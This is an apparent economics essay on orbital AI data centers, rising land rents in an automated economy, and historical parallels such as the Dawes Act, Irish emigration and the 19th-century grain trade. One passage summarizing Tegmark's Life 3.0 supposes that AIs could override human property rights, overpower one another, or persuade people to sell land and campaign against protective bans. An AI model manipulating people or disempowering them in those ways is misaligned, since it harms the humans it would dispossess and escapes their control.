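Reaching $100 depends on SpaceX's Starship, a much larger rocket designed to be fully reusable. Forethought estimates that launches would cost about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX threw away the whole rocket each time, $228 if it reused only the booster and $93 if it flew both stages ten times. By early 2026, SpaceX had reused a booster but had not recovered an upper stage to fly again. Google's researchers instead assumed that the price keeps falling by 20% each time the total mass launched doubles, which would bring it to $200 by about 2035 if Starship flew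 180 times a year.

Other estimates are less favorable. BCG, a consulting firm, calculates that orbital data centers would now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground, and about 1.5 times as much in a decade. In *To Boldly Go*, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) expect orbital and ground costs to be equal in the late 2030s. Beals, who leads Google's project, told NPR that he did not expect orbit to be cheaper within five years. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) concludes that general computing for users on Earth would pay only if satellites were light, long-lived, busy nearly all the time and very cheap to build and launch.

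### Whether shortages on Earth push computing upward

Companies have good reasons to look for alternatives to building data centers on the ground. New ones often wait years for a grid connection, gas turbines are in short supply, and local opposition is growing. SpaceX got its license for a million satellites ten months after applying. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision, but the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

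A long wait to start computing on Earth can cost a company more than the added expense of orbit. If hardware that lasts five years sits idle for one of them, its owner loses about $5,100 per kilowatt. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, orbit would cost about $10,600 more per kilowatt than the grid over five years. A company that could launch immediately would therefore roughly break even if orbit saved it a two-year wait.

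But a company can avoid the wait without leaving Earth. Forethought estimates that a data center with its own solar panels and gas turbines costs slightly less than one on the grid. xAI has reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas power in Memphis to get its computers running sooner. Turbine makers can also expand their factories. Shortages of power and permits have made companies interested in orbit, but so far companies have mostly responded by building differently on the ground.

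Google expects to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on computing infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, more than six times as much as in 2022. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, so Google's budget would pay for three to five of them. Their combined power would be at least a million times that of all the AI chips on Google's satellite.

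Forethought cites forecasts that companies will build about 100 gigawatts of data centers on the ground by 2030. In the slower of its two orbital scenarios, SpaceX launches about four gigawatts in 2031, using three flights a day. Forethought expects orbit to hold little of the world's computing before 2030 but thinks much of the new construction could happen there later in the decade. Bain & Company also expects orbital computing to begin growing in the early 2030s.

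Processing images from other satellites already makes sense in orbit, because the satellite doing the processing can send down a short answer instead of all the data. BCG adds that some governments may pay extra to process data in orbit if it must never cross a border. Answering questions from people on Earth should work too, since the added delay is small and a single satellite may soon be able to run a large model.

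Training AI models in orbit is difficult, but a population of AI workers could still grow there while training stayed on the ground. Developers need to train a model only once before running millions of copies, and most of the copies could work on separate satellites.

### What the satellites still need from Earth

Moving a data center to orbit frees a site and its power supply, but the satellite and its chips still come from factories on Earth. Forethought thinks that by the time Starship is cheap enough, chip production may limit the growth of orbital computing more than launches do. In that case, each chip sent to orbit would be one fewer on the ground. This would ease humans' competition with AI for electricity, but not for copper or factory equipment.

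Launches use energy as well. A Starship burns around 1,000 tons of methane per flight. If its 150 tons of cargo were satellites that generated a kilowatt for every 30 kilograms, they would take about four months to generate as much energy as the methane contained. That is a small part of their five-year life, but the estimate leaves out the energy needed to make the satellites.

The satellites burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives. Van Berkel describes a US government simulation in which 10,000 tons of satellites burning up each year left enough aluminum oxide particles to change temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5 K. Keeping a million satellites in orbit would mean replacing 200,000 a year. If each weighed three tons, the amount burning up would be 60 times the amount in the simulation.

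Dawn-dusk orbits could also fill up. Google's researchers expect them to have room for terawatts of computing. Five terawatts would be about a quarter of all the power humanity uses now, but if demand for power doubled every year, that would cover only about four months of growth. Once these orbits were full, AI operators would have to use less convenient orbits or go farther from Earth.

None of this shows whether an economy in space could grow from its own materials, as the lunar factories in Metzger's plan would. Cheaper launches would help start such an industry, but building a million satellites in Texas would provide little experience of making solar panels from Moon dust. SpaceX also told investors that it hopes to develop industry on the Moon, and that this work is at an early stage.

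## What rising rents would do to human owners

Nearly all new AI computing is still built on land that people own, and it draws on the same power grids as households. If property law held throughout the AI boom and nobody lost land to force or fraud, landowners would grow rich while humans without property struggled. But many owners could also end up with nothing, because rising land prices would give them strong reasons to sell.

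### Owners and everyone else

In the simplest model of an automated economy, from *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), output depends on capital and the sum of human and machine labor. Machines can do anything a worker can, so wages fall as machines multiply. Everything except human labor can be mass-produced, so no fixed resource limits growth, and the owners of machines collect most of the income. If the economy also needs land, competition for it among machines and people raises its rent, as competition among farmers did in Ricardo's examples.

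Suppose landowners receive 5% of output, and the number of workers (human and AI) and the stock of capital both double ten times while land and technology stay the same. Under the formula Barnett used for wages, output and the rent on every acre would rise about 720-fold, while the wage would fall by 29%. A worker's wage would then rent only about a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology would not change that fraction, because in this formula it raises wages and rents by the same factor. It would help workers only if it let them live on less land, for example by growing food in factories or putting more homes on each plot.

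The human population could shrink even if no one starved, because people might decide they could not afford the space to raise children.

Rents would not rise in every case. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) models people who spend their money on an automated good, land and everything else. If the automated good becomes ten times cheaper and they buy five times as much of it, they spend half as much on it as before and bid up land with some of the savings. If they buy 20 times as much, they spend twice as much on it, which leaves less for land, and rents fall. But only consumers want land in this model. AI operators looking for sites would bid for it no matter how people spent their money.

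Song also works out how much land each person would use. If people spend half of what is left after buying the automated good on land and half on everything else, the share of land each person uses is the average of their share of land ownership and their share of other purchasing power. Someone who owns no land but has average other purchasing power would use half as much land as the average person, and someone with neither would use none.

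Hanson expects humans in the em era to own a falling share of all wealth while their total wealth rises fast. If the em economy doubled 12 times in a year and human investments doubled 11 times, humans would be about 2,000 times richer, but their share would have halved. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, who earn no wages but are rarely killed or robbed. He advises anyone who wants to survive in an em world to own a variety of assets instead of relying on wages.

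Many people have nothing to invest. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% own no stocks. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

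Owning a home might not help much, because most of a typical house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and Trammell expects both to matter less in an automated economy. More than 400 acres of pasture in Montana cost about as much as the median American house, so a homeowner may own very little of what AI operators would want. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* guessed that more than 1% of Americans could easily live on land rents.

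Poor countries would face a similar problem. Trammell credits the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with the observation that these countries have been catching up with rich ones because they have plenty of underused labor, which would lose its value once machines could replace it. A few have valuable natural resources, but resources bring in only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of them.

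People who expect this have a reason to save as much as they can beforehand. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models AI labor replacing human labor all at once, with households receiving AI labor according to their wealth at that moment. The more this allocation favors the rich, the harder rich households compete and the less the poorest have at stake.

People without property would fare better if customers kept wanting human service for its own sake. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which labor adds only a little to people's well-being, but they tire of everything machines make. Increasing capital from one unit to ten then cuts the ratio of spending on capital to spending on labor by a factor of about 800, and nearly all income goes to workers. But this works only if the people with money have had enough of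 what machines can make. An AI company that wants to run more copies of its AI would keep bidding for land, and a well-paid waiter would still have to outbid it for somewhere to live.

### Why owners would sell

Investors value land by adding up the rent they expect from it, counting later rent for less. If rent grows steadily, the sum comes to

price = rent / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return they could get elsewhere and g is the yearly growth in rent. With r at 5%, a plot that rents for $1,000 a year is worth $20,000 if rents stay flat and $100,000 if buyers expect them to grow by 4% a year. The owner still receives $1,000 this year in either case, but a buyer who expects growth will pay 100 years' rent for the plot instead of 20.

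Selling for $100,000 isn't necessarily a mistake. At 5%, the money earns $5,000 in its first year. A seller who spends $1,000 of that and reinvests the rest has an income that grows 4% a year, as the rent does. A seller who spends the whole $5,000 each year lives much better at first, but after 41 years the interest no longer covers the rent on the plot they sold. In a faster economy, with returns of 100% and rents growing 80% a year, that would happen in less than three years.

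Today, a family that spends its inheritance can rebuild its savings from wages. Trammell argues that in a fully automated economy the family and its heirs could almost never recover.

Even a careful owner might sell to a buyer who was more patient or more optimistic about rents. Suppose a plot's market price is $100,000. An owner who needs money soon, and would want a 7% return to wait, would value it at only about $33,000. So would an owner who was content with 5% but expected rents to grow by only 2% a year. Both would gladly sell at the market price. An AI that never aged or retired could be very patient, so over time more of the land would probably pass to AIs, if the law let them own it.

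Property taxes add to the pressure, because the owner must pay them in cash while much of the land's value lies in future rent. A yearly tax of 1% of the land's price lowers what buyers will pay, so the formula becomes rent / (r − g + 0.01). The plot is worth about $16,700 if rents stay flat, and the tax takes a sixth of the rent. If rents grow by 4% a year, the plot is worth $50,000 and the tax takes half. A farmer whose land is valuable only because someone might build a data center there someday would owe the tax without receiving any extra income.

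Owners also have to buy what other people's land produces. A family that owns its house but no farmland would pay more for food as rents rose, and might have to sell part of the garden to afford it.

Inheritance divides the remaining land. If a 160-acre farm passes to two children in each generation, eight great-grandchildren end up with 20 acres each. Few of them could make a living farming a plot that small, and after only a few sales a developer would own most of the original farm.

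### What space would do to land prices

Land prices would start to fall as soon as buyers expected cheap sites in space, long before anyone had built them. The table gives the price of the same plot, assuming it rents for $1,000 in the first year and investors can earn 5% elsewhere.

| What buyers expect rents to do | Price of the plot | First year's rent as a share of the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
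| Stay flat | $20,000 | 5% |
| Grow 4% a year forever | $100,000 | 1% |
| Grow 4% a year for 40 years, then stay flat | $45,000 | 2.2% |
| Grow 4% a year for 10 years, then stay flat | $27,000 | 3.7% |

If news convinced buyers that expansion into space would stop rents from rising ten years from now, the plot's price would fall by almost three-quarters overnight. Tenants' rents would still rise for those ten years. An owner who had borrowed $50,000 against the plot would owe nearly twice what it was worth, and the lender might force a sale.

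Land in special locations would lose much less value. Suppose $300 of the plot's rent pays for sunlight and room, which space can also supply, and $700 pays for being next to a dense city of AI workers. If expansion into space stops only the $300 from growing, the plot's value would fall from $100,000 to $76,000. A remote desert plot with the same rent, all of it for sunlight and room, would fall from $100,000 to $20,000.

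If expansion into space lowered rents on Earth, landlords would lose income, as European landowners did when cheap grain arrived from America in the late 19th century. Tenants would gain, but many of them would not be people. Suppose humans own 100 plots, and they rent 90 to AI operators and ten to humans without land. If competition from space cut the rent on each plot by $200, the landlords would lose $20,000, of which $2,000 would go to the human tenants and $18,000 to the AI operators.

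In this example, expansion into space helps the poorest humans but makes humans as a whole poorer, unless they also own the AI companies or can tax them.

### Land and power prices near data centers

Some landowners have already made large sums from AI. In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, 96 of them sold about 1,700 acres to the data center developer QTS for $586 million (ScienceBlog, *Ninety-six landowners in Salem Township, Pennsylvania sold about 1,700 acres*, 2026), or about $345,000 an acre. Each seller received from about $1 million to more than $35 million.

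Space Daily's *A Wisconsin family sold 173 acres at Port Washington* (2026) describes a family that received $10.2 million for land, about 17 times its fair market value of $590,000. Developers spent at least $125 million on more than 1,500 acres around the same project.

Some landowners refuse to sell even for very large sums. A Pennsylvania farmer turned down nearly $16 million from data center developers (Roepel 2026, *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers*), and a Kentucky family refused $26 million for their farmland (Tom's Hardware, *Kentucky family snubs $26 million offer to convert their farmland*). But one refusal does little to stop a developer who can buy from the neighbors.

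So far, AI has made a few places extremely valuable without making farmland scarce. US farm real estate averaged $4,500 an acre in 2026, up only 3.4% in a year, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Farmland Values Climb to New Highs as Cash Rents Hold Near Records*. The land in Salem Township sold for about 77 times that average, but news reports tend to cover the most spectacular deals.

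The effect on household electricity bills is smaller and harder to measure. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour in the areas they studied (reported in Nordqvist 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). A household that uses ten megawatt-hours a year would pay $17 more. For industrial customers, the estimated increase was $5.40 per megawatt-hour.

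An MIT working paper estimated that data centers had raised household electricity rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the July 2026 average of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is roughly twice the effect the Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers found. National averages can also obscure differences between households. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* describes a study in which poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost.

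It is not clear that growing demand has raised electricity prices overall. R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Friday* reports that rates have mostly risen more slowly in the states where power use has grown fastest. One possible reason is that poles and wires cost about the same however much power they carry, so a large new customer can reduce what others pay toward them. Data centers may also choose states that already have cheap power and spare grid capacity. In either case, households could still face higher rates once a utility had to build expensive plants and lines for its new customers.

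Utilities can still build more power plants, so electricity is not yet a fixed resource like land. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centers could use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, according to EconoTimes. That would strain the grid, but Barnett's formula describes a far more extreme case, in which AI workers have doubled many times and nobody can add to the supply.

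### How Native Americans lost land under the Dawes Act

Owners can lose most of their land even when nearly every transfer is legal. The Dawes Act of 1887 allowed the US president to divide tribal reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. Officials treated much of the remaining land as "surplus" and opened it to settlers.

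In 1906, Congress let officials end the trust period early for owners they considered competent. These owners could then sell their plots but also had to pay property tax, and many lost their land to unpaid taxes or debts. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres were surplus land, and about 27 million had belonged to individual owners.

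Land transfers under the Dawes Act were legal but not always voluntary. The Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could dispose of tribal land without the tribe's consent, and officials gave some owners full title they hadn't asked for, which made them liable for tax on the land. The Act is therefore poor evidence of what owners would freely choose to do, but better evidence that property rights offer little protection when the people who want the land also write the law. Humans would be in a much stronger position than the tribes as long as they controlled the legislature.

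Inheritance caused trouble even on plots that stayed in trust, because heirs shared ownership instead of dividing the land. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract worth $8,000 that had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent.

### Land that nobody can sell

Humans already own most of the useful land, so a law against selling it would let them keep living on it however high its price rose. Power needs a different rule because people use it up. Each person could have a permanent right to a certain amount every year, or an income that rose with the price of power.

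When Congress ended the Dawes policy in 1934, it indefinitely extended the limits on selling trust land. Native American holdings stopped shrinking, and the government now holds about 56 million acres in trust. But banks are reluctant to lend against land they cannot easily seize. A ban on land sales would also have to cover long leases, because an owner who takes 99 years' rent in advance has more or less sold the land. It would not help people who owned no land when it began.

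In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a more selective ban in a scenario he calls the libertarian utopia. Superintelligent AIs own most of the world and agree on only one rule, to respect private property, including human property. Robots and computers fill the machine zones. In the mixed zones, AIs live alongside humans, and land is so expensive that most human owners have secured a guaranteed income for themselves and their descendants by selling a little of it. In the human-only zones, early residents agreed never to sell to non-humans, and people live much as they do now, but with more money and less disease.

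The income from those land sales would have to rise with rents. Otherwise the descendants, like the seller who spends all the interest, would have an income that buys less land every year.

Tegmark doubts that the arrangement would last. One AI might overpower the others, and AIs that could do every job better than people would have little reason to respect human property. He doesn't expect them to be grateful to humans for creating them, noting that people owe their existence to their genes but still use birth control. Even AIs that obeyed the law could encourage political campaigns to lift the ban, or persuade people to sell their land. An opponent of technology, for example, might sell some to save a sick child. Persistently low birth rates alone could also cause humans to die out within a few thousand years.

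A ban on selling to non-humans also would not have prevented the sales in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, because the buyers were human-owned companies. To keep AI off the land, a zone would have to regulate both who owned it and what people built there. Tegmark's human-only zones do ban advanced machines, so their residents would have to defend that rule as well as the ban on sales.

### Trusts and a share of the rent

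A trust can hold property for a family without letting any member spend it all. Trammell expects trusts to become more important in an automated economy, because heirs who lost their fortune would have no wages to rebuild it. He also suggests governments might need to limit how quickly people can spend their assets. But a trust only preserves what someone puts into it, so it helps the quarter of Americans without wealth only if someone else funds it.

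In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revive Eric Drexler's proposal for an Inheritance Day, on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of all the unclaimed resources in space. People could trade a small part of their share immediately, and a trust would release the rest gradually, because hardly anyone has experience managing such property. Peterson and colleagues see a possible model in Poland's privatization of its state companies, which gave 27 million people vouchers in investment funds, but they admit that nobody knows how to define equal shares of space.

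Since the plan takes nothing from existing owners, it should meet less opposition than most forms of redistribution. Its main weakness is the delay before any income arrives. If space took 15 years to produce income, then at annual returns of 5%, a claim on it would be worth about half as much today as one that paid immediately. At annual returns of 100%, it would be worth about 1/33,000 as much. Anyone who needed money for this year's rent would have to sell the claim for almost nothing. The trust would prevent that sale but would not provide the money for rent.

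A tax on the rental value of land could help at once, because land already earns rent. If a government took all of the rent and divided it equally among its people, each person would receive exactly enough to rent an equal share of the land. This would hold however high rents rose and however many AIs were bidding, as long as the AIs received no share. If people could not transfer their right to this income, nobody could lose it through a bad sale. The tax would not reduce the supply of land, since owners cannot make less of it or move it abroad.

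Current landowners would pay for all this. A tax on the full rent would reduce the price of their land to zero, and a tax on half the rent would halve it. Trammell adds that assessors find it hard to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system. The sums are also modest for now, since if natural resources earn 5% of the world's income, sharing that 5% equally would give each person about $600 a year. If output grew a hundredfold and the share stayed the same, each person would receive about $60,000 a year.

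Whether governments would impose such a tax is a political question. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that Marx was right about downward pressure on wages and growing concentrations of capital but wrong to predict a crisis, because liberal institutions steered industrial countries away from the worst outcomes. Wages are now far higher than in his time. The comparison is encouraging, but industrial workers could put pressure on employers by striking, because factories could not run without them. People whom nobody needed to employ would lack that power and would have to rely on their votes.

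Trammell thinks democracy could survive this change. He also thinks sharing wealth would become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. Taxing capital would be the harder problem, since owners can move it to wherever taxes are lowest, and he lists outer space among the places where it might escape every country's laws. Land on Earth cannot move, so it might be the easiest thing left to tax, but competition from space would lower its rents and leave less revenue to share.

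## What past frontiers did for those who stayed behind

People without land have often escaped high rents by moving to places where land was cheap. Malthus concluded in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that emigration was useful to an overcrowded country as "a partial and temporary expedient" but could never make room for a population that kept growing.

### Malthus's reasons

Founding a colony was expensive and often fatal. France landed 12,000 men in Guiana in the rainy season, with only tents and sheds for shelter, and about 2,000 came home. New colonies also started with more people than their fields could feed, so the home country had to supply them until the harvests improved. The people who most needed to leave could not pay for this. Even once a colony was secure, many of them stayed home because they loved their families and distrusted the agents offering passage. Malthus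 doubted that emigration had ended distress among the British poor even in the years before the American Revolution, when moving to America was unusually easy.

Some of these problems would also affect machines. A lunar factory would need supplies from Earth at first, and an AI worker whose wage only covers its running costs couldn't save up for a launch. But an investor could pay for the launch, and family ties wouldn't keep a machine on Earth.

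Malthus's arithmetic applies more strongly to AI populations than it did to people. He assumed that Europe without Russia had 100 million inhabitants. If their number doubled every 25 years, it would reach 1.6 billion after a century. Even a generous increase in Europe's food would, by his figures, feed only 500 million people, so the other 1.1 billion would have to be shipped abroad.

Malthus did describe one case in which the poor would gain a lot. If a tract of rich land as large as Britain were suddenly added to the country and let out in small farms, the improvement would be "sudden and striking", and the rich would complain about the price of labor. But the gain would not last, because a second Britain provides room for only one doubling of the population. That takes 25 years at the rate in his example and one year for an AI population that doubles annually.

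Malthus thought emigration helped most when a boom had ended and the population had not yet adjusted. Britain was in this position in 1816 and 1817, when workers raised during the war years were still entering the labor market after demand for labor had fallen. AI populations would rarely need this kind of help, because an operator can switch off surplus copies within hours.

### Turner's safety valve

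Americans were more hopeful about open land. In his best-known essay, *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* (1893), the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that free land and its steady retreat westward "explain American development". He wrote it after the 1890 census reported that the country no longer had a frontier. He later called the frontier a "gate of escape" for people whose employers or rulers pressed them too hard. The safety-valve thesis is the claim that open land relieves pressure on wages and land in the settled region by drawing people away.

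During the Depression, Franklin Roosevelt and several of his allies cited the loss of free land as a reason for new economic legislation, according to *Economic Validity of the Safety-Valve Doctrine* (1941).

*Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America* (Ferrie, 1997) reviews historians' objections to the idea that the frontier was a safety valve for eastern workers. Murray Kane argued that eastern laborers were too poor to move and did not know how to farm. Clarence Danhof added up the cost of making a farm and found that it was expensive even where land was cheap. Carter Goodrich and Sol Davison searched western newspapers for people who had come from a handful of New England cities, and concluded that the number of urban laborers among them was too small to detect. In 1945, Fred Shannon calculated that at least 20 farmers had moved to town for every industrial worker who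 moved to the land, which would make the cities the real safety valve.

Ferrie tested the claim by finding 4,938 men in both the 1850 and 1860 censuses. City and town dwellers made up 33% of the sample but only 24% of those who moved to the frontier. The exception was laborers from larger towns, who were somewhat more likely to go than rural craftsmen and office workers. But only 24 of the migrants were such laborers, and the difference disappeared once Ferrie allowed for how much each man could expect to gain. The men who left tended to be those who would have done worse than average if they had stayed.

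The better defense of Turner doesn't depend on who moved. George Murphy and Arnold Zellner in 1958, and Ellen von Nardroff in 1962, argued that all these labor markets were connected. If a farmer's son from Massachusetts goes to Iowa instead of a cotton mill, the mill has one fewer applicant and has to pay slightly more, even if no mill worker moves to Iowa. Ferrie writes that this view is now largely accepted.

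The argument matters for AI because the AIs best suited to space might not be the ones that compete most directly with humans. If proof searches and simulations moved to orbit, they would free power and sites on Earth for everyone else to bid on. But the argument establishes only the direction of the effect, which could be tiny.

### What emigration did to wages

Ireland is the extreme case. After the famine of the 1840s, so many people left that by 1914 the population was little more than half its earlier level. Real farm wages doubled between 1860 and 1913, though Ireland industrialized slowly.

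To find out how much of this was due to emigration, *The Impact of Emigration on Real Wages in Ireland, 1850-1914* (Boyer, Hatton and O'Rourke, 1994) first estimates how many people would have lived in Ireland if nobody had left after 1851. Adding the emigrants and their natural increase gives 9.8 million in 1911. But families were larger in counties that had lost more people, which suggests that births replaced as many as half of the emigrants. Allowing for that reduces the estimate to 6.5 million, close to the 1851 population. The actual population in 1911 was about 4.4 million.

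They then added the extra workers to a model of the Irish economy in 1907 and 1908, in which farms, factories and services compete for labor. In each range below, the first figure is based on the smaller population estimate and the second on the larger.

| If nobody had emigrated | Capital stays where it is | Capital moves freely between countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farm wages | 16% to 29% lower | 6% to 11% lower |
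| Land rents | 50% to 120% higher | 39% to 96% higher |

When a country has more workers, wages fall much less if capital can move, because investors send more machines there. Rents rise a lot either way, because land can't be moved. Conversely, emigration cut Irish rents by between 28% and 55%.

The wage figures may overstate how much emigration raised wages for those who stayed. Begley, Geary and Stark (2016), in *Convergence in the pre-1914 Atlantic economy*, note that earlier work relied on a small part of the male workforce. Using average pay for all wage earners, they find that Irish wages generally caught up with British ones more slowly than recent studies had suggested.

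Taylor and Williamson (1994), in *Convergence in the Age of Mass Migration*, applied a simpler method to 17 countries between 1870 and 1910. In their model, the effect of migration on the wage is

Δw/w = −[(1 − θ)/σ] × ΔL/L

where w is the wage, L is the labor force, θ is labor's share of output, and σ measures how easily employers can replace workers with capital and land. They put σ at 0.62. If labor receives 60% of output, losing a tenth of the workforce raises wages by about 6.5%. They estimated that without migration, 1910 wages would have been 31% lower in Ireland, 23% lower in Italy and 10% lower in Sweden, and 12% higher in the United States.

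By this calculation, migration accounted for more than all of the narrowing in wage gaps between the 17 countries, since the gaps would have widened without it. But the calculation holds capital fixed, and European capital was crossing the Atlantic too. A later summary, Williamson's *The Economics of Mass Migration* (1998), put migration's share of the narrowing at about 70%.

Capital weakens the comparison with AI even more. An Irish laborer who sailed to Boston left behind any plough or cart he used, but an AI worker is largely made of capital. If AIs move off Earth, their chips and power supplies go with them, and the people who stay gain only more land per worker. Removing half of all labor and half of all capital from Earth would raise wages there by only 3.5% and cut rents by 48%, according to the wage formula Barnett used, with landowners receiving 5% of output. Emigration raised Irish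 wages more partly because Ireland was a farming country, where output depended more on land.

Emigration can also change politics at home. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz studied Sweden, which lost about a quarter of its people to the United States. Severe frosts in the 1860s drove many farmers to leave, especially from places near the main ports, so the researchers could compare districts that lost many people for reasons unrelated to their politics with districts that lost few. Where more people had left, unions later had more members, more workers joined the general strike of 1909, left-wing parties won more votes, and local governments spent more on welfare. Karadja and Prawitz argue that workers had more bargaining power when they could credibly threaten to leave.

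This result is less encouraging for humans than it looks. In Sweden, those who stayed could have left too, which gave them bargaining power with employers. If AI companies could move to orbit and people could not, the companies would gain that power instead. A government that relied on taxing them to pay pensions, as in Moravec's plan, would have to keep its taxes low enough that they stayed.

### Land abroad and food at home

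Foreign land can help people at home even if none of them moves there. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz used the term "ghost acres" for the land Britain would have needed to produce what it imported from the Americas. Replacing American cotton with British wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of sheep pasture, roughly two-fifths of Great Britain. Replacing the sugar and timber would have taken additional land. The imports let Britain feed and clothe a growing population without running out of fields, though enslaved people grew most of the cotton and sugar on land that settlers had taken from Native Americans.

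Grain followed later in the century, as railways and steamships made it cheap to move. Wheat cost 58% more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, but only 16% more in 1913. Kevin O'Rourke's *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913* (1997) found that the imports lowered the rent of European farmland and raised real wages in Britain, where far more people bought bread than grew wheat. In countries where much of the workforce farmed, the loss of farm work could cancel the benefit of cheaper bread. *Mass Migration, Commodity Market Integration and Real Wage Convergence* (Williamson, O'Rourke and Hatton, 1993) concludes that trade and migration were the two forces that brought wages in the Atlantic economy closer together.

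Williamson measures their combined effect by dividing the unskilled wage by the price of an acre of farmland, which shows how much land a laborer's pay could buy. Between 1870 and the First World War, this ratio rose 2.7-fold in Britain and 2.3-fold in Sweden and Denmark. It fell on the frontier, to less than half its 1870 level in the United States and a quarter in Australia, as newcomers filled land that had once been nearly free.

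Computing from space could lower land rents on Earth, as American wheat did in England. Suppose an hour of AI work on the ground costs $1, including 30 cents in rent for the site, and an operator in orbit can supply the same hour for 80 cents. Ground operators have to match that price, so they can pay no more than 10 cents in rent, and the site's owner loses two-thirds of that income. Nothing on Earth has to move for this to happen. Answers from orbit are also easier to ship than wheat, because they arrive in milliseconds at almost no cost.

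A human who does the same job as the AI is in the position of a farm worker, because the most anyone will pay for an hour of that work has fallen from $1 to 80 cents. If all rents fall by two-thirds and other prices stay the same, a worker who used to spend 40% of each paycheck on rent, including the rent built into the price of food, is about 9% better off. One who spent 20% is about 8% worse off. People who live on a fixed pension or basic income are better off.

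European landowners fought their losses. France and Germany put tariffs on imports, and the ratio of wages to land prices rose only 1.8-fold in France and 1.4-fold in Germany. In Spain, which was also protectionist, it did not rise at all. Human landowners could likewise press for a tax on computing from orbit. If they succeeded, they would keep their rents at the expense of tenants who would have benefited from cheaper sites.

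### Rushing for free land

The rules for claiming a frontier affect how early people go there. Under the Homestead Act of 1862 and its successors, the US government gave land, at first up to 160 acres each, to settlers who lived on it and farmed it for several years. Settlers eventually acquired about 270 million acres this way, more than a tenth of the country's land.

In *The Race for Property Rights* (1990), the economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill argue that giving land to whoever settled it first wasted much of its value. Suppose a plot will be worth $400 once the railway arrives, but farming it before then costs the settler $50 a year. People will keep arriving earlier to beat one another. Ignoring interest, someone will be willing to settle eight years before the railway arrives, and the losses will use up the whole $400. If the government auctioned the plot instead, the winner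 would pay up to $400 for it and wait for the railway.

Early settlers also built roads, wells and towns that made life easier for later settlers. This benefit partly offsets the waste, and it's hard to say whether the West as a whole filled too early or too late.

A similar rule for the Moon or the asteroids would give AI operators a reason to leave Earth before leaving was profitable. Humans on Earth might like that, because industry in space would be larger by the time Earth filled up. But the early settlers would waste rockets, chips and robots that were already scarce on Earth. An auction would slow the rush and raise money that governments could share with people who own no land, but governments would have to agree on who had the right to sell an asteroid.

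### Why copies would fill the gap

Emigration shrank Ireland's population only because people left faster than births replaced them. By Boyer and colleagues' figures, about 1.3% of the population left each year, roughly twice the excess of births over deaths. An AI population that doubles every year would stay the same size on Earth only if the number of AIs leaving each year equaled the number there at the start of that year.

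Even if AIs left Earth, the sites they used would not necessarily stay empty. Irish families needed decades to replace, at most, half of those who left, whereas an operator can start a new copy on a vacated server within minutes. An AI that emigrates by radio can send a copy of itself and keep working where it is. If an operator ships the hardware away, the site is free only until someone else finds it worth renting.

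Moving AIs from Earth to space would therefore do little by itself. A lower price for whatever AIs produce could help, because it reduces what their operators will bid for land. The grain trade is thus a better guide than emigration to what space could do for humans on Earth. Cheap grain kept English rents down for as long as the shipments continued, whereas the effect of emigration disappears almost at once if the population grows to replace those who leave.

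The Irish also had a strong reason to go, since an unskilled worker in an Irish town in the early 1870s earned about 39% as much as one in America. *After the Famine* (Hatton and Williamson 1993) found that emigration slowed as that gap narrowed. AI operators would compare profits in much the same way. If AIs are much more productive close together, as Hanson expects, a remote colony might be less profitable than a crowded city on Earth, however high the city's rents were. If AIs can work far apart, operators would move until rents on Earth had fallen enough to make staying as profitable as leaving. Either way, operators would stop leaving while Earth was still full of AIs.

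The Atlantic economy also adjusted slowly. Shipping costs fell by about 1.5% a year for 70 years, and Irish farm wages took half a century to double. Relief at that pace helped people whose numbers changed slowly. An AI population growing twofold every year would double 50 times in that half-century if it had the resources.

### Landlords, tenants and people in the way

Humans who own good sites for computing would resemble English landlords in the 1880s, when imports of American wheat lowered farm rents. They would collect less rent than if space had stayed closed, but the English landlords kept their houses, their votes and the protection of the courts. The comparison fits best if AI operators have to rent their land, humans write the laws, and industry in space grows early enough to compete before anyone is tempted to change those laws. Humans without property would then resemble British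 laborers, who gained from cheap bread. Part of that gain could disappear if AI workers, unlike American wheat, competed with humans for jobs.

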